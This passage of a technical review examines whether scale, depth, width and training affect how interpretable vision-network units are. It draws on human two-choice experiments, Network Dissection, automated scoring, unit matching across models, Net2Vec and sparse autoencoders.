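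The draw excluded the first convolutional layer, since researchers can interpret its filters by looking at them. In the convolutional networks other than InceptionV1, it covered the remaining convolutional layers, normalisation layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of blocks with shortcuts. In the vision transformers, the researchers used only the feedforward layers, which process each patch of the image separately. In InceptionV1, they followed earlier studies and used only the last layers of each module. This choice was narrower than in the other convolutional networks and may have raised or lowered InceptionV1's score.

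The researchers chose 84 units per model based on a pilot study in which they and their lab colleagues compared InceptionV1 with Robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by 10 percentage points, and the researchers treated a difference of at least that size as practically relevant. They calculated that detecting it would take 86 units per model and 30 answers per unit, but used 84 units so that 63 participants answering 40 questions each would cover every unit exactly 30 times. The design is therefore suited to finding large differences between models and could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

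More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave 133,310 answers about 767 units. The researchers mixed five questions with obvious answers into each session and rejected participants who got more than one of them wrong, worked implausibly fast, or nearly always chose the same position on the screen. This left 76,000 answers for the analysis. The researchers released the accepted and rejected answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so that others could look for properties that make a unit easy to understand.

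### Similar scores for small and large models

With natural exemplars, all nine models scored about 80%. ConvNeXt and ViT, the most recent designs, scored lower than InceptionV1. The researchers plotted the scores without listing them, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives two, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer. Feature visualizations helped participants less than natural exemplars did in every model tested with both.

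Most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This supports their conclusion that scale did not help, but gives much weaker support to the idea that newer models are harder to understand, which they suggest more cautiously in the paper. On their web page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they call InceptionV1 "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models" without that caution.

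DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers as InceptionV1, and ResNet-50 has more than twice as many, yet neither network's units were easier to understand. Network Dissection had ranked a ResNet and a DenseNet as more interpretable than InceptionV1. Both results can be right, because a wider layer can match more concepts even if each unit is no easier to understand. The two-choice score, by contrast, is an average over units, so extra units raise it only if they are easier to understand than the rest.

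A smaller human test also showed no benefit from depth. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied feature visualizations of units in the output layer, then saw two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each. They then picked the copy they thought activated the unit more. Results did not differ significantly between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers. A vision transformer was significantly harder to interpret than either. Output units represent whole classes such as "goose", so this test provides little evidence about the layers in between.

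Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models had units that were easier to understand. The nine models classified between about 60% and 85% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but their two-choice scores varied much less. Scores with natural exemplars did not depend on accuracy, and scores with feature visualizations fell as accuracy rose.

The researchers then ranked the models by how closely their decisions matched people's on an existing benchmark. Models with more human-like decisions did not have more interpretable units either. This result undercuts the researchers' first reason for expecting scale to help. A network's decisions about what is in a picture can evidently match people's while its units respond to things that people find hard to identify.

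The evidence against the superposition argument is less direct. WideResNet-50 has more units per layer than ResNet-50 but was no easier to understand. However, the researchers did not measure superposition, and a wider network may use its extra units to store more features, which would leave it just as crowded. The argument could still hold for a network whose width grows faster than the number of features it learns.

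### Layer position

For each model, the researchers averaged the scores of the units drawn from each layer and compared each average with the layer's relative position, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the averages always rise from one layer to the next, −1 if they always fall and about 0 if there is no trend.

| Model | Correlation between layer position and score |
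|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 0.64 |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.39 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.28 |
| ViT | 0.26 |
| DenseNet | 0.17 |
| ResNet | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.09 |
| WideResNet | −0.16 |

Only the correlations for the two CLIP models were statistically significant. The correlations were much smaller for the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret but early layers harder.

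The near-zero correlations are weak evidence that position does not matter, because each layer's average comes from very few units. DenseNet-201 has more layers than the 84 units sampled from it, so most of its layers contributed one unit or none. With so much noise, a modest trend would be hard to see.

These results are also consistent with the finding that later layers detect more complex things. People may find a unit that detects stripes as easy to predict as one that detects dogs. A unit can score well on the two-choice task if it responds to any consistent pattern that people can see, whereas Network Dissection also records what kind of concept the pattern is.

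Scores differed far more between units of the same model than between models. The researchers tried to explain these differences from the units' activation maps. They expected a unit to be easier to understand if it responded strongly in one small area of the image, or if it responded to few images. Neither property reliably predicted a unit's score. Local contrast in the map, which measured the first property, had correlations with the score between −0.24 and 0.14 in the seven convolutional networks.

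### Harder query images

A score of about 80% suggests that people understand these units fairly well, but the score depends on using query images that activate the unit very strongly or very weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images, taking the stronger one from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the weaker one from the corresponding low percentile. They kept the reference images as extreme as before.

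An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but roughly 12,000 training images activate it more strongly, compared with fewer than 200 for the query images in the easy version. Using 99th-percentile query images was enough to make accuracy fall sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature visualizations as references, accuracy dropped close to chance (50%).

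Almost every unit became harder to predict as the images became less extreme, but the drop was much larger for some units than for others. Units with high scores in the easy version were not reliably the ones people could still predict in the harder versions. Someone who looks only at a unit's top images may therefore have a confident and roughly correct idea of what it responds to most strongly, but be unable to predict its response to most other photographs.

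The harder versions would be unfair if a unit's strongest responses came from a different kind of image than its moderate ones, because the reference images would then show the wrong kind. To check, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen InceptionV1 units. Each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong responses. This only partly answers the objection, because InceptionV1 was not in the harder test, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars can have a smooth distribution if its responses to the two overlap.

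By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every difficulty, but accuracy declined just as clearly for those 63 alone.

Both networks in the harder versions are ResNet-50s, so the researchers did not test whether a deeper or larger network would keep more of its score as the images became less extreme. Their finding that scale makes no difference applies to the easy version, where all the models may look similar because the question is simple.

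### Whether single units are the right place to look

The study assumes that features line up with single units rather than combinations of them. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that people did much better than chance, so studying single units cannot be entirely misguided. They accept that this does not rule out other ways of storing features.

Their reply supports the method better than the conclusion about scale. If larger networks spread each feature over more units, the average unit would get no clearer, but the network might still contain clear directions that the test did not examine.

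Colin and colleagues tested directions instead of units in six vision transformers. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Participants saw what activated a direction and either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond or described in words what it represented. Clicks were scored from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

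Two of the transformers were trained on labelled photographs, and the larger of them had the highest click score, 86. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are general-purpose models. They are about the same size as the larger labelled model but scored between 71 and 80. None of the interpretability measures correlated significantly with ImageNet accuracy, so studying directions instead of units did not show that more capable models are easier to interpret. With only six models, however, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

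One comparison favours the larger model. The smaller transformer trained on labels had a click score of 80.3, nearly six points below the larger one, and people agreed slightly less about what its directions represented. However, their descriptions fitted the images equally well for both models.

The click scores did correlate with how narrowly a direction's responses were concentrated in the image (0.91 across the six models). The 2023 study found no such relationship for local contrast, but it compared individual units within each network, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of whole models.

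### Too few models and other ways to explain units

Nine models are a small sample for a general conclusion about scale. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that tests with people are expensive, so they chose models that cover a range of sizes, designs and training data. Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They could not include the largest vision model of the time because its developers had not released the weights, but they thought more models were unlikely to change the trend. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, later compared 835 models using an automated version of the score, and InceptionV1 again came first.

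The 2023 team grants that, in theory, large models could already be easy to interpret and researchers may not have found the right way to explain their units. But the team points out that it used the two best and most common methods, natural exemplars and feature visualizations, and neither showed any improvement with scale. The two methods often disagreed about which units were easy, though. The correlation between a unit's two scores was 0.46 in WideResNet-50 and 0.37 in InceptionV1, but only 0.11 in ResNet-50. The team therefore accepts that another method might lead to different conclusions.

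### Scores without useful reference images

The two-choice task may favour some networks over others. Participants can sometimes answer correctly by elimination, since the weakly activating images show what the unit does not respond to. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the vision transformer from the 2023 study. They replaced the nine strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal little about the unit. Participants should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer.

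Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable between architectures. ResNet-50's original score of 83% is 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's 80% is more than 26 points above its own, so the transformer ranks higher once the baselines are subtracted.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. With a baseline of 60%, a network can gain at most 40 points, whereas one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Dividing each gain by the largest possible one gives

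$$\frac{83-60}{100-60}\approx 0.575 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6}\approx 0.569$$

for ResNet-50 and the transformer respectively, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences between architectures in the two-choice task, including InceptionV1's lead over newer models. It covered only two of the nine models, so the baselines of the others, including InceptionV1 and DenseNet-201, remain unknown.

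## Whether depth itself explains the ranking

ResNet-152 had the most layers and the most unique detectors of the four networks that Bau and colleagues compared in 2017. But it also had the widest last layer, as well as shortcut connections and a normalisation step that AlexNet lacks, so the ranking alone is not enough to tell which of these differences produced the detectors. When the same team varied width and normalisation in AlexNet, each changed the number of unique detectors.

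### Counting concepts or dividing by units

The networks' ranking depends on how one adjusts for size. Zhou and colleagues also divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, and VGG ranked first by this ratio. They kept the raw count as their main score because it "better measures the diversity and coverage of emergent interpretable concepts".

The choice makes a large difference. The AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained on scenes detects 40 distinct objects with 256 units, a ratio of 15.6%. ResNet-152's last layer has 2,048 units, so it would need to detect 320 distinct objects to match AlexNet. It detects 84. The same calculation for the other object counts from Network Dissection gives:

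| Network | Training data | Distinct objects per unit | Units that detect any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 15.6% | 32% |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 4.1% | 38% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 8.2% | 19% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 3.7% | 42% |

Dividing the count by the number of units replaces a bias towards wide layers with a bias towards narrow ones. Broden has 584 object labels, so a 2,048-unit layer that detected all of them would reach a ratio of only 28.5%, whereas a 256-unit layer could in principle reach 100%.

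The last column avoids both problems, because it includes units that repeat a concept and does not grow automatically with width. By this measure, ResNet-152 leads slightly on Places and by a lot on ImageNet. Its lead is therefore not due only to having eight times as many units, at least for objects. This does not show that the lead comes from depth, since the two networks differ in many other ways.

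### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width in a preliminary experiment. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and connected the average of each unit's map directly to the scene classes. This left six layers with weights instead of eight. After training on Places365, the network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more unique detectors. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues tripled every convolutional layer except the first. That network was about half a percentage point more accurate than the standard one and also had many more unique detectors.

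A network can therefore have more nameable concepts despite having fewer layers. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of width, because averaging the maps also changes how the classifier uses each unit, which might itself encourage units to detect whole objects.

Widening the last layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may need only a limited number of them. A simple calculation shows how a limited number would produce this pattern. Suppose that 30% of units detect something, whatever the width, and that each detector is equally likely to match any of *C* = 100 concepts. With *m* detectors, the expected number of distinct concepts is

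$$U = C\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)^{m}\right].$$

| Units in the layer | Detectors | Expected distinct concepts | Distinct concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77 | 54 | 21% |
| 768 | 230 | 90 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 307 | 95 | 9% |
| 2,048 | 614 | 100 | 5% |

The units in every row are of the same kind, yet the count almost doubles, with most of the gain coming from the first tripling, and the ratio falls by three quarters. The figures are invented, but they resemble the real difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152 on Places. Layer width, rather than depth, could therefore explain much of ResNet's higher count.

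The AlexNet with 2,048 units in its last layer would be a better comparison for ResNet-152 than the standard AlexNet, because ResNet-152's last layer is equally wide. But when Zhou and colleagues discuss width, they compare the widened networks only with the standard AlexNet. Width cannot explain the whole ranking either, because VGG-16 scores higher than GoogLeNet on scenes even though VGG-16 has half as many units in its last layer.

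A wider layer can also make single units harder to understand. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The fully connected layer before the output had 20 neurons in one network and 2,048 in the other, and both networks classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly. Feature visualization of randomly chosen neurons produced images that looked somewhat like digits in the narrow network but not in the wide one. The researchers also found no small group of neurons in the wide network that behaved like those of the narrow network.

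Whole-layer visualizations gave the opposite result. Gilboa and Gur-Ari used activation atlases, which group images by their whole-layer activations, average them within each group, and synthesise an image that produces each average. The wide network's atlas was easy to interpret and showed more detail than the narrow one's. It separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, 2s with a loop from plain 2s, and 7s with a crossing line from those without. On CIFAR-10, networks with 64 and 2,048 neurons had similar accuracy (83% and 82%), but only the wide one separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

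These results suggest that a wide layer can hold more recognisable information while spreading it more thinly over its neurons. They do not contradict the AlexNet experiment, which measured how many concepts the best-matching units covered, not what a typical unit looked like. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the images by eye, used small datasets and examined a fully connected layer instead of convolutional units.

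Gilboa and Gur-Ari also traded depth for width, training fully connected networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters, from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to twenty layers of 250, to predict how far a digit had shifted sideways. All did about equally well. When the researchers kept the learned features and trained only a new last layer to identify the digit, the wide, shallow networks did much better. They conclude that the capacity to keep information the task does not need is tied more closely to width than to depth. The experiment did not test how easily people can interpret a layer's units.

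### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a common mean and spread within each batch of training images, which usually speeds up training. Zhou and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of unique detectors fell markedly. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the drop, because networks trained from different starting weights scored similarly on this measure.

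Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its activations during training. This could reduce the number of unique detectors, just as the random rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer did. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it.

Batch normalisation lowered AlexNet's score without changing its depth. ResNet and DenseNet, the top two networks in the ranking, both use it, while the original AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet designs predate it. If batch normalisation lowers the score in every architecture, something else in ResNet and DenseNet, possibly depth, more than makes up for the loss. The effect might instead be specific to AlexNet.

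Later evidence from ResNets complicates the explanation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation experiment on layers inside the residual blocks of a ResNet-50. The percentage of interpretable units tended to rise as the rotation moved away from the original units, and the same happened in a ConvNeXt. In some layers of modern networks, then, single units are no more interpretable than rotated combinations of units, which fits the idea that training can leave concepts unaligned with units. A score based on single units can therefore change with the choice of layer inside a block.

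### Concepts missing from Broden

Broden does not label everything that a unit can detect, such as the curves that some InceptionV1 units respond to. A unit tuned to an unlabeled feature counts as interpretable only if its responses happen to overlap with a labeled concept, even when a person can easily see what the unit detects.

The vocabulary also groups together things that a network may have learned to distinguish. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, while Broden has one label for dogs. If ResNet-152 had fifty units that each responded to a different breed, they would add only one concept to its score. This could partly explain why networks trained on ImageNet score lower. Most of Broden's scene and object labels also come from a dataset of annotated scenes, which may raise the scores of networks trained on Places.

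These gaps could affect the ranking, since there is no reason to assume they lower every network's score in the same proportion. A network that learns finer or less familiar features could lose more of its score than one that learns broad categories. The gaps may also help explain why widening AlexNet beyond 768 units added few concepts, since some of the extra units may detect things that Broden has no label for.

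Network Dissection can also count a unit as a detector when people shown the images that activate it most might not be able to say what it detects. The cut-off is low, so most of the unit's mask can lie outside the concept. Colin and colleagues criticise the method for treating a match with a concept as interpretability. They think its vocabulary and its restriction to single units limit it further.

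### Coverage and clarity

The results of Network Dissection and the two-choice task can both be right because they measure different things. The number of unique detectors is how many different nameable concepts a layer's units match, while the two-choice score measures how well people can predict a typical unit's response.

Suppose one network has 100 units in a layer and another has 800, and people predict the units of both correctly 80% of the time. If the smaller layer covers 30 concepts and the larger one 70, the larger network has more than twice the Network Dissection score but the same two-choice score. Adding 200 units that people can predict only at chance would lower the larger network's two-choice score to 74% without reducing its concept count.

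The comparison between ResNet-152 and AlexNet fits this account, since ResNet's extra units mostly repeat concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that scale brought no benefit in the nine models they tested on people also fits. But the two teams used different versions of some architectures and sampled different layers, so coverage and clarity may not be the only reason their results differ. Measuring both on the same units would settle the question.

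A layer with high coverage is more likely to contain a unit that detects a given concept, such as airplanes. But explaining every step of a network's decision requires dealing with all of its units, including the unclear ones.

### An automated version of the two-choice task

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that compares images, so that they could study far more than nine models. Their machine interpretability score uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which its developers tuned to match human judgements.

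The program receives the same images as a person: the strongly activating references *E*⁺, the weakly activating references *E*⁻ and two queries, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, of which *q*⁺ activates the unit more. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The probability that the program gives the right answer is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big),$$

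where σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.4 and −0.1, so the bracket equals 0.5 and the program favours the right answer. If the two queries resemble the references equally, the bracket is zero and the program is guessing.

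The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks. The researchers fitted only one parameter, the constant α, which adjusts the program's confidence. They set it using human answers for 5% of the units from the 2023 study.

They then compared the score with human scores for the units from the 2023 study. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. With about 30 human answers per unit, random variation limits the unit-level correlation to roughly 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the maximum.

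The researchers also used the score to make predictions about units that people had not yet seen. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and a ResNet-50, and gave 236 people the usual two-choice task. Participants did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones, and their performance had a correlation of 0.85 with the automated score. This is stronger evidence than the first check because the predictions came before the human answers.

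The automated score covered more than 70 million units in 835 models. Scoring them with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units were about equally clear in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the worst units. The models whose units varied most in score had a distinct group scoring only slightly above 0.5.

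Unlike in the human study, units were less clear in more accurate models, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. The researchers saw the same pattern while training one ResNet-50. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that a network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a deeper network's units might be less clear because the network is more accurate.

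Average scores started high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of a network, rose steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and position was 0.85, but the researchers calculated it from 30 group averages, which hides most of the variation between units. They summarise the result as deeper layers being more interpretable, but by "deeper" they mean later within a network, not in a network with more layers. The fall near the end is relevant to Network Dissection's ranking, which used only the last convolutional layer.

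Wider layers tended to have higher scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the linear correlation between relative width and score was 0.94, but it was calculated from only five group averages. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that widening a network's layers, rather than adding more of them, could make it more interpretable. They acknowledge that width may be a proxy for other factors, and in most convolutional networks the wide layers are also the later ones. Among the nine models from the human study, WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, scored below the original.

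The score shares the main weakness of the human task. Its formula uses the weakly activating references, so the program can also answer by elimination. Colin and colleagues found that the advantage this gives people differs between architectures, and the same may be true for the program. The best and worst models differ by only 0.11, so even a small bias of this kind could change the ranking.

### Comparing networks that differ only in depth

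Recent studies come close to testing the effect of depth but don't isolate it. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied how vision transformers represent the angle of a striped pattern. At nine points along each network, they measured whether patterns with similar angles produced similar activations. They tested five families of models in several sizes, from 22 million to more than a billion parameters.

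Mohan and colleagues found almost identical results for small and large models in four families when they compared layers at the same relative position. The larger models in these families generally have both more layers and wider ones. The exception was AIMv2, where results changed substantially with size. Its models all have 24 layers and grow only in width. The researchers conclude that the training method matters more than scale. Their study supports comparing layers by relative position, but they measured one simple feature in transformers and did not test whether people can interpret a unit.

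In Colin and colleagues' click test, both transformers trained on labels have 12 layers, but the larger one is twice as wide and scored higher. The four general-purpose models have the same depth and width as the larger one but scored lower, which suggests that training matters too.

No study seems to have compared convolutional networks that differ only in depth and measured how interpretable their units are, although suitable networks exist. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers have the same type of block and the same layer widths, and differ mainly in the number of blocks. ResNets with 18 and 34 layers form another matched set, with narrower layers. Zimmermann and colleagues' 835 models include several of these ResNets, some trained with the same recipe, as well as VGGs with and without batch normalisation. Their main analysis groups models by accuracy, and layers by type, position and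 width, but it does not group models by number of layers.

A test of depth would have to control at least the following factors.

| Factor to hold fixed | Evidence that it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Layer width | Tripling AlexNet's last layer produced many more unique detectors |
| Normalisation | Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced its unique detectors |
| Training data and objective | Transformers of equal size differed by 15 points in the click test |
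| Length of training | A ResNet-50's automated score rose quickly and then declined |
| Layers sampled | Automated scores rise and fall along a network |

Accuracy is harder to control because adding layers usually improves it. Researchers could compare networks after equal amounts of training or stop training each one at the same accuracy, and the two methods might give different results.

The number of layers is an imperfect measure of depth in networks with shortcuts, because signals can bypass some layers. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) accounts for this by estimating effective depth separately from layer count. By this estimate, ResNet-34 has a depth of 18, slightly less than VGG-19's 19, although it has nearly twice as many layers. The two numbers are the same in plain networks, but these become hard to train beyond about 20 layers. A test on plain networks could therefore cover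 only a small range of depths, while a test on ResNets would cover a large range of layer counts but a smaller range of effective depths.

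## Whether shared features lie in single units or in combinations

Network Dissection, the two-choice task and the unit matching of Li and colleagues all examine one unit at a time. Their results are a fair guide to what a network has learned if its features lie in single units. If features are instead directions that mix several units, two networks can share a feature even though no unit in one resembles any unit in the other, and a count of single-unit detectors can miss many nameable concepts that a network represents. Some of the reported differences between networks would then reflect how they arrange features among their units rather than which features they have.

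Suppose one unit in network A detects wheels, while network B spreads wheels and three other features over four units. The four features are independent and have equal variance, and each of B's units mixes them all with weights of +½ or −½. Each unit's correlation with A's wheel unit is then 0.5 or −0.5, so one-to-one matching finds only a weak match. But adding B's four units with the right signs and halving the sum recovers the wheel feature exactly. With sixteen features spread over sixteen units in the same way, the correlations shrink to 0.25 in size, but recovery is still exact. Under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units, recovery is only approximate.

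### Matching units in eight vision models

The best evidence for single units comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), a search for matching units in eight models with different designs and training. Three are ResNet-50s, one trained on class labels, one on captions and one without labels. Two are vision transformers trained without labels. The other three are generators, largely convolutional networks that produce images from random numbers.

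A generator cannot take a photograph as input, so the researchers had it produce 1,600 images and ran those through the other models. They resized the activation maps to a common size and computed the same correlation as Li and colleagues, but between units in any two layers instead of only the same layer. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most correlated units. This rule removes one-sided matches. A unit that responds to almost everything may be the closest partner of hundreds of units, but it can match at most five.

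To find features common to all the models, the researchers kept the generator's units that had a match in all five other networks. They then merged generator units that matched each other, because several units can respond to the same thing. About 50 concepts typically remained. For photographs of people holding fish, these included heads, hands, shirts, the fish, contours and shading. Because the method uses no labels, it can find features that are not among Broden's labeled concepts.

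Fifty is a small number compared with the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 alone. The rule is strict, though, because one missing match in five networks excludes a unit. It is also lenient in that it sets no minimum correlation, so even the best match can be poor. The researchers acknowledge that correlations can be spurious. In one image, a matched pair of tongue units responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible.

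They also used the matched units to edit images. When they searched for an input that lowered the activation of one or two chosen units in a generator, beer disappeared from a glass or food from a plate. These edits link those units to visible content in the generator, but do not test whether the matching units play the same role in the other networks.

### More shared units in larger models, but a smaller share

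Some of the same researchers later studied how the number of matching units changes with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined only transformers, including vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They used a stricter rule, under which each unit had to be the other's single best match. The number of matches *R* grew with the number of units *N* as

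$$R = cN^{\alpha},$$

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%.

Two controls suggest that the matching rule did not create this trend. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number of matches did not grow steadily with network size. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. These controls address the concern about the lack of a minimum correlation better than the 2023 study did, although they were run on different models.

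The researchers also tested how clear each unit was by giving GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most activated it and asking whether they showed one coherent feature. In the OpenCLIP family of vision models, the fraction of shared units that passed rose with model size, while the fraction of other units that passed fell. Judging by top images alone can make a unit look clearer than it is, but the result offers one explanation for why average clarity does not improve with scale. The number of clear units can grow while the number of unclear units grows faster.

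Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a simple model. Let feature *r* have importance *w*ᵣ, which falls with its rank as *r*^−β, where β is greater than 1. Let *s*ᵣ measure how cleanly the best single unit isolates the feature, as the ratio of the variance that the feature contributes to the variance from everything else. A network has a limited capacity for isolating features, proportional to its number of units, and allocates it to achieve

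$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N.$$

The logarithm means that making a clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, an extra bit of capacity is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1$$

for features up to rank *r*₀, and zero beyond it. If β is 2 and *r*₀ is 30, the tenth feature scores 8, the twentieth 1.25 and the thirtieth 0. The total capacity used grows roughly as *r*₀ to the power β, so *r*₀ grows as *N* to the power 1/β. With β equal to 2, a network needs four times as many units to give twice as many features a clean unit of their own. Separately trained networks should agree on these clean units and mix the remaining features in different ways.

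The model assumes that networks trained on similar data have similar features and that features always outnumber units. It therefore shows how the evidence for single units and the evidence for combinations could both be right, but not that networks work this way. Dravid and colleagues add that matching individual units misses shared computation that networks carry out in groups of units.

### Combining units to match a concept

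Network Dissection's rotation test compared single units with random directions, and the units matched concepts much better. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single unit with a combination of units chosen for the task, and the combination usually performed better.

They used the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels and several convolutional networks, mainly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they learned one weight *w*ₖ for every unit in a layer and predicted which pixels show the concept:

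$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big).$$

Here *A*ₖ(*x*) is unit *k*'s activation map, *T*ₖ is the same threshold as in Network Dissection, and the bracket equals 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction includes every pixel above one half. Giving one unit all the weight amounts to Network Dissection's method. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single unit on training images, then compared the weighted combination with the single unit on other images. They repeated the comparison with 1,189 concepts on a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains the concept.

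| AlexNet layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Detecting the concept in an image |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit. In conv5, the combination did worse than the best unit at detecting 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples, too few to fit so many weights. The decline in the middle column may mean that later units align better with concepts, but small objects are also harder to mark in later layers, where the maps are coarse.

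Most concepts needed only some of the layer's units. In conv5, accuracy at marking a concept's pixels peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination, and this correlation was significant for 82% of concepts in conv5. A single unit that detects a concept is therefore often part of how the layer represents that concept, but not all of it.

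Combining units improved scores by a factor of 5 to 6 in self-supervised networks and by a factor of 2 to 4 in networks trained on labels. Network Dissection may therefore have found few object detectors in self-supervised networks partly because they spread objects over more units. Fong and Vedaldi's results agreed with the earlier ranking of VGG-16 above GoogLeNet, but they attributed the difference to map size, which is 7 × 7 in GoogLeNet's last module and 14 × 14 in VGG's last convolutional layer. GoogLeNet's module 4e, which also has 14 × 14 maps, did better than VGG when both were trained on ImageNet.

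They also compared how networks arrange concepts. For every pair of concepts, they computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. In AlexNet's conv5, for example, "dog" was closest to "cat" (0.81) for marking pixels and to "muzzle" (0.73) for detecting concepts in an image. These tables of similarities between concepts can be compared across networks of different widths, like the tables of similarities between images used in CKA. For detecting concepts, the tables for two self-supervised networks, one trained on sound and the other on tracking objects in video, were quite different from the others.

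Net2Vec uses labels to search for combinations of units, a weakness that unit matching avoids. A combination that locates dogs shows that the layer's activations contain enough information to do so, but not that the rest of the network uses that combination.

### Curve detectors missing from InceptionV1's units

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without using labels. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as a baseline *b* plus a sum of learned directions *d*ᵢ, each with a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) that cannot be negative. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that computes their strengths to minimise

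$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations that use few directions. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise lower it by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains more directions than there are units.

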